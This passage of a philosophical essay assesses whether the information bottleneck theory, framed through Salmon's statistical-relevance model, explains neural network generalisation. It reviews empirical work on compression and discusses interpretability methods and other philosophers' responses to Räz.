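There is a respectable argument that it should. Suppose someone divides the inputs into $K$ groups before seeing any training data, and the learner only has to choose "yes" or "no" for each group. That leaves $2^K$ possible rules. With $n$ randomly drawn examples, a standard argument shows that, with 95 per cent confidence, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate in training by at most

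$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

In the 2017 task, training on 85 per cent of the patterns gives about 3,480 examples. The bound is then 0.08 with the 64 groups and 0.64 with all 4,096 patterns kept separate. The second bound is useless because random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5.

The argument fails if the learner uses the training examples to choose the groups, as a neural network does. The networks that memorised random labels sorted their training pictures by label, which is drastic compression, but predicted the labels of new pictures no better than chance. A valid guarantee must also account for how much the trained weights depend on the particular training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues derived a bound for deep networks in 2023 that includes both this dependence and the degree of compression. Such a bound shows that compression can limit overfitting under certain conditions,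 but not that compression is why ordinary networks generalise.

Compression in the hidden layers is also not necessary for generalisation. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) note that reversible networks, whose hidden layers can be used to reconstruct what came before, generalise as well as the best conventional ones. A defender of the compression explanation could answer, as Darlow and Storkey do in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020), that reversible networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information so that the final step can discard the latter. That is plausible, but it explains generalisation by separation rather than compression.

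The measurements on binary networks give the causal claim little support. Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations between the information left in a layer and accuracy on held-out data, for different datasets, architectures and layers. In twelve cases, networks that kept significantly more information were more accurate, and in only four was it significantly the other way round. The rank correlations ran from −0.76 to 0.86, where a positive number means that compression went with worse performance. (Two of the twelve involve layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates.)

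These figures don't show that compression is harmful. Much of the variation came from changing the strength of a penalty on large weights, and too strong a penalty makes a network lose useful information as well as irrelevant information. The total $I(X;T)$ doesn't separate the two kinds of loss. Saxe and colleagues separated them in one experiment, where 30 inputs mattered to the answer and 70 were pure noise. Information about the noise rose at first and then fell, while total information showed no compression. Learning to ignore irrelevant inputs is closer to what Salmon had in mind when he excluded factors that make no difference, and it doesn't require a separate compression phase.

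Adilova and colleagues raise a further difficulty for Räz. They examined about 500 trained models of eight architectures, including transformers, the design behind today's language models, on five datasets of images and text. Their networks contained noise during training, which keeps the information finite. Low information about the input did not reliably go with tight clusters of inputs from the same class, and under some training settings the relationship reversed. This makes sense because a layer can lose information either by drawing similar inputs together or by obscuring their details with noise. Only the first resembles sorting cases into Salmon's groups. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation influences both measures rather than resulting from them, but they leave this for later work.

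### Language models

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*. They used 10,000 samples of web text to follow the training of three OLMo2 language models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They treated the preceding text as the input and the following text as the outcome, and estimated information by softly assigning each internal representation to a set of random directions. The two larger models went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, which took up most of their training. The smallest model completed the fitting phase but then drifted slowly away from optimal compression.

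Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. The ratio of a model's information about the outcome to its information about the input had a correlation of 0.52 with its average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the input alone had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, and information about the outcome alone had almost no correlation with it. One would expect this pattern if good models kept the information in the input that is relevant to the outcome and discarded the rest.

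This is still a correlation between models that differ in their data, size and training methods. Testing the causal claim would require changing the amount of compression while holding everything else fixed, and nobody did that. Another measure, how much information a model's representations carry about which of two answers people prefer, predicted performance better, with a correlation of 0.76. The estimates, like the earlier ones, also depend on an artificial blur. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work showing that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information, and notes that transformers tend to preserve information because connections carry a layer's input past it.

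The claim that these models approach the optimum is weaker than it sounds. Conklin and colleagues measure closeness to the line $I(X;T) = I(T;Y)$, on which every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the outcome. No summary can do better than this if it gets all its information about the outcome from $X$. But in many of their estimates, including those behind the correlation of 0.52, $X$ is only the current token, a word or part of a word, whereas the model's representation also depends on earlier words. The representation can therefore contain information about what comes next that the current token lacks, so the line is not a strict limit. The only direct comparison of trained layers with a calculated optimum that Räz could draw on is still the one from 2017, which used 4,096 artificial patterns and 30 bins per neuron.

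## What does the argument say about interpreting networks, and how has it been taken up?

Understanding a neural network is different from using one to understand the world. A computer scientist might ask why networks work on new data, while a doctor might ask what a diagnostic network reveals about a disease. If the bottleneck theory were right, it would help the computer scientist. Räz claims much less for the doctor, since he holds that a network gives strictly weaker insight into its subject than Salmon's SR model would.

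### Is a network's insight weaker than Salmon's?

The reasoning is that a homogeneous partition keeps all the predictive information in the data, while a bottleneck summary loses some of it. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, Salmon's three groups have risks of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. If $\beta$ is 20 and each patient must go into exactly one group, the best bottleneck summary has two groups: older smokers, with a risk of 0.50, and everyone else, with a risk of 0.125. These two groups keep 0.087 of the 0.119 bits of information about heart disease. Anyone with the three-group table can work out the two-group table, but not the other way round.

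Räz's claim holds for summaries that solve the bottleneck problem exactly. The formula for the best soft partitions uses nothing about a record except its outcome probabilities, so two records from the same Salmon group have the same chance of landing in each bottleneck group. The bottleneck group is then a blurred version of Salmon's group and can't contain any information about the outcome that Salmon's lacks. ("Strictly" is slightly too strong, because nothing is lost when the input settles the label and $\beta$ is above 1.)

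The argument's conclusion doesn't follow for trained networks, which may be far from the optimum. A layer's exact outputs usually identify the input, so the layer keeps all the predictive information along with many distinctions that are irrelevant to the prediction. These irrelevant distinctions make it a poor explanation by Salmon's standards.

A more basic weakness is that people can't read a network's weights the way they can read the clinic's table. Even if a layer sorted patients into exactly Salmon's groups, a doctor who saw only the final predictions would not learn what the groups were. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart holds that scientists gain explanatory understanding from a network only if it contains a correct explanation and they know what it is, have good reason to accept it and can draw inferences from it. He describes networks that forecast the weather almost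 as well as a leading physical model, although their makers used almost no meteorology. The networks' success doesn't show whether they contain any law, cause or mechanism.

Researchers can sometimes get more than a partition from a network. In one of Beisbart's examples, researchers trained a network on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the design, so Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". In another example, researchers ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without the warming influence of human emissions, and it reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when that influence was included. This points to a cause if no other relevant factor changed along with emissions, and the researchers had to know that from elsewhere. Räz's limit therefore seems right for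 networks on their own, but not for networks combined with other knowledge.

### Are such models unfit for high-stakes decisions?

Räz also suggests that models which discard predictive information may be unfit for high-stakes decisions. The two-group summary illustrates this concern. Suppose the clinic offers a scan to anyone whose risk is at least 0.15. With Salmon's three groups, it scans 600 patients and finds 180 of the 200 who are ill. With the two groups, it scans only the 200 older smokers and finds 100 who are ill. The 400 patients with a risk of 0.20 get no scan because the summary groups them with people at much lower risk.

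However, the alternatives discard information too. Suppose half of those 400 patients are older non-smokers and half are younger smokers, and a doctor decides whom to scan by age alone. The over-60s have a risk of 0.35 and everyone else 0.10, so the doctor scans 400 patients and finds 140 who are ill. Age carries only 0.067 bits of information about the disease, less than the two-group summary does. Yet the doctor's 200 extra scans find 40 more ill patients, or one for every five scans, which is better than the clinic's threshold requires. So the number of bits a model discards doesn't determine whether it is fit for a decision. That also depends on which patients the loss affects and how much the resulting mistakes harm them.

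The clinic can't avoid the problem by keeping every distinction in its records, since in a small sample many of them are noise. The realistic alternative to a network is often a simpler model that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, worries that such models may predict less well and so capture less of the facts. But he cites evidence that they perform about as well as opaque models on tabular data, where each column has a plain meaning, and concludes that people should prefer them there if this evidence holds up. The clinic's records are of this kind. This is a better argument against using networks in such cases than the one about discarded information, because it compares networks with something the clinic could use.

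### Why networks generalise, as a problem of interpretability

Some philosophers doubt that "interpretability" names a useful goal at all. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) summarise Maya Krishnan's argument that people want interpretable models in order to justify relying on them, detect discrimination or combine them with human judgement, and can pursue each of these goals without mentioning interpretability. Beisbart and Räz reply that understanding a model may be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. Krishnan also doubts that theories of scientific explanation matter much to this field.

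Räz's 2022 paper largely avoids the first objection because it addresses only why networks generalise, a question clear enough to try to answer without first defining interpretability.

The doubt about theories of explanation is harder to dismiss. Researchers can test whether compression causes generalisation without having heard of Salmon, and if it doesn't, the bottleneck theory fails even if it fits Salmon's model. In the later chapter Räz concedes that fitting a candidate explanation into a philosophical theory doesn't make it a good explanation, since philosophers agree on no such theory. His example is Hempel's model, which some bad explanations satisfy. Some also satisfy Salmon's model, as the theatre example showed. The SR model is still of some use because it specifies that a successful answer must show which differences between inputs a network ignores and that those differences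 are irrelevant to the label.

To classify kinds of interpretability, Räz asks what one wants to explain and what one uses to explain it. He distinguishes five parts of machine learning:

- the system in the world;
- the data sampled from it;
- the function from inputs to outputs that the trained model computes;
- the model itself, including its weights;
- the procedure that trains it.

The bottleneck theory is meant to explain the function's accuracy on new data in terms of the model and the training procedure.

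Saliency maps use the trained model to explain something much narrower, a single output. For a photograph that a network labels "cat", a saliency map highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the "cat" score most. It describes the network's behaviour only near that photograph, and a similar photograph may have a very different map. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, also cite tests of whether the maps change when one scrambles the network's weights or its training data. Some widely used saliency methods failed these tests.

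Other methods test for human concepts inside a network. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for example, uses pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that don't. It finds the direction in a layer's activity that separates the two sets, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a label such as "zebra". This can show that a trained network is sensitive to stripes, but TCAV doesn't examine training, so it can't explain why the network learned to use stripes or why using them works on new pictures.

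A theory of generalisation would not explain why a bank's model rejected a particular loan applicant. But Räz thinks it is a mistake to assume that facts about a model's inner workings are useless to people in her position. They may want to explain only the output, but a good explanation of it might draw on the model and its training.

Räz's classification of the bottleneck leaves out the data. The networks that memorised random labels had the same design and training procedure as networks that generalised, and only the labels differed. The model and training procedure alone therefore cannot explain why one function generalises and the other doesn't. The bottleneck theory can accommodate this, since $I(T;Y)$ depends on how inputs and labels are related. Elsewhere in the chapter, Räz allows that the eventual explanation may have to describe the kinds of data on which networks do well.

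He writes there that no satisfactory explanation of generalisation exists yet, and he doesn't treat the bottleneck theory as an exception. For other open problems he uses the notion of a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows how something could come about but not that it does so in fact. For example, mathematicians have proved that certain simple linear networks cannot get stuck at a poor solution during training, but it isn't clear how far the same reasons apply to ordinary networks. Given the evidence on compression, the bottleneck theory of generalisation is at most an explanation of this kind.

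### Can scientists learn from networks that they don't understand?

Sullivan defends an optimistic answer in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main limit on scientists is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not their poor understanding of the model itself. For instance, climate scientists whose program calculates factorials don't need to know which algorithm it uses, as long as the results are correct.

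Räz and Beisbart object that networks differ from the factorial function, which has a short definition that covers every input. Nobody has such a definition for recognising handwritten digits. Even with only 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are about $10^{236}$ possible pictures, and the standard dataset has labels for 70,000. People know what the network should do with those pictures and must hope that it does something sensible with the rest.

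Räz and Beisbart grant that opaque networks can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses. If "understanding" means only that, they find Sullivan's thesis plausible but weak. Explaining a phenomenon takes more, because a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. They mention a hospital's pneumonia model that was accurate for most patients but harmfully wrong for some. In the hospital's records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them intensive care straight away. A model that learns this pattern will rate them as low-risk, and a hospital that relied on it might send them home.

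Räz and Beisbart think a theory of generalisation would help. They argue that if a theorem guaranteed that a network performs well even in the worst case, the network would probably not rely on spurious correlations for the most part. That seems too optimistic for the usual guarantees, which assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. In that population, asthma is associated with a lower death rate, so a model that uses this association can satisfy the guarantee.

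Salmon's criterion doesn't help either. If asthma changes the recorded probability of death among otherwise similar patients, the homogeneous partition must separate patients with asthma from those without it. So even a correct bottleneck theory would not tell scientists whether a network had picked up causes or just useful signs. They would need to know which features the network uses and why these are associated with the outcome. The second question is close to what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, and Räz and Beisbart accept that this can't be cleanly separated from understanding the network. They are right that poor understanding of networks limits what scientists can explain with them, but explaining generalisation would remove only part of this limit.

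### Buijsman's mathematical reading

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, uses Räz's case to argue that some explanations of machine learning resemble explanations in mathematics. On this view, a network is an abstract object that many different computers can run, and strictly speaking only the computers have causes and effects. This is consistent with Räz's view, since he also wants explanations that cite no causes.

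Buijsman classifies the case as what the philosopher Marc Lange calls an explanation by constraint, in which mathematics limits what could have happened. For example, a mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because three does not divide 23. Similarly, the bottleneck sets a trade-off between compression and prediction for every learning method, and networks make that trade-off in a particular way. Buijsman also reads the case as an explanation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, since networks would have overfitted much more without the compression phase.

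The two readings depend on the disputed evidence to different degrees. The trade-off is a mathematical fact and would hold even if every experiment on compression were flawed. But it only sets a limit, so it can explain why no network does better than a certain amount, not why networks do well. A table that stores the training examples is subject to the same limit and is useless on new data. Explaining why networks do well also requires the claim that they come close to the limit, which is empirical and rests largely on the 2017 experiment.

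The second reading depends entirely on that evidence, and the linear networks that generalised without compressing count against it. When Buijsman presents the example, he reports the compression phase as observed and doesn't mention the dispute about it.

Buijsman's other example of a constraint works better. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease, and that a test estimates each person's risk. A theorem shows that, apart from special cases, the test must be unfair in at least one of three ways. Its estimates may be systematically too high or too low for one sex, the average estimate for healthy people may differ between the sexes, or the average estimate for carriers may differ between them. This explains why designers keep failing to satisfy all three standards, just as the pattern of bridges in Königsberg explains why walkers kept failing there. But a limit on what is possible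 rarely explains a success, such as generalisation.

Buijsman also discusses the difficulty of saying what gives a non-causal explanation its direction, which affects Räz's account too. Smoking carries as much information about heart disease as heart disease does about smoking, so mutual information can't determine which explains which. For a network's individual outputs, Buijsman appeals to the order in which a program runs, since the computer needs the input before it can calculate the output. A general mathematical constraint involves no such order. Training does come before anyone uses the network on new data, so the claim about the compression phase involves an order, but the evidence for that reading is weaker.

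### How have other philosophers received the paper?

The paper has received little discussion. Räz cites it in his later chapter and in both of his 2022 articles with Beisbart, one of which lists it among proposed explanations of why networks succeed. The only traceable discussion by other philosophers is Buijsman's treatment of the example and two footnotes by Oliver Buchholz, though there may be other citations. Buijsman uses the example without Salmon's theory, and neither he nor Buchholz examines the equivalence proof or asks whether the SR model is a good account of explanation.

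Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, focuses on prediction. The reference class problem is that a person belongs to many groups with different statistics, and it is unclear which group's statistics should guide a prediction about that person. Buchholz illustrates it with Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight of his trips, and the estimate for the first seven relied on data about 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers at that airport and, through his day job, to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge.

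Salmon's answer was to use the broadest homogeneous class, one that takes account of every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones. Buchholz argues that networks can find such classes in data with very many features. He infers that they use all the relevant features because they fit the training data perfectly, and only relevant ones because their training favours simple solutions with small weights. But networks trained in the same way also fit randomly labelled pictures, whose features are irrelevant to the labels, so a perfect fit doesn't show that a network has found the relevant features.

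In a footnote, Buchholz credits Räz with arguing that networks achieve homogeneous partitions by getting rid of irrelevant information. This overstates Räz's claim, which is that networks only approximate such partitions.

Beisbart's article on explanatory understanding does not cite the 2022 paper, even though he and Räz have written together on closely related questions. Beisbart mentions Salmon's 1971 account only to call it implausible, because he holds that explanations are arguments and Salmon denied this. But he counts a description of causes or mechanisms as an argument, perhaps an incomplete one, because it must lead to a statement about what it explains. Räz's version of the SR model could qualify in the same way. Salmon had a reason to deny that explanations are arguments, since he wanted to explain improbable events and no good argument concludes that an improbable event will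 happen. Räz explains only how one variable depends on others, which follows deductively from the partition and its probabilities.
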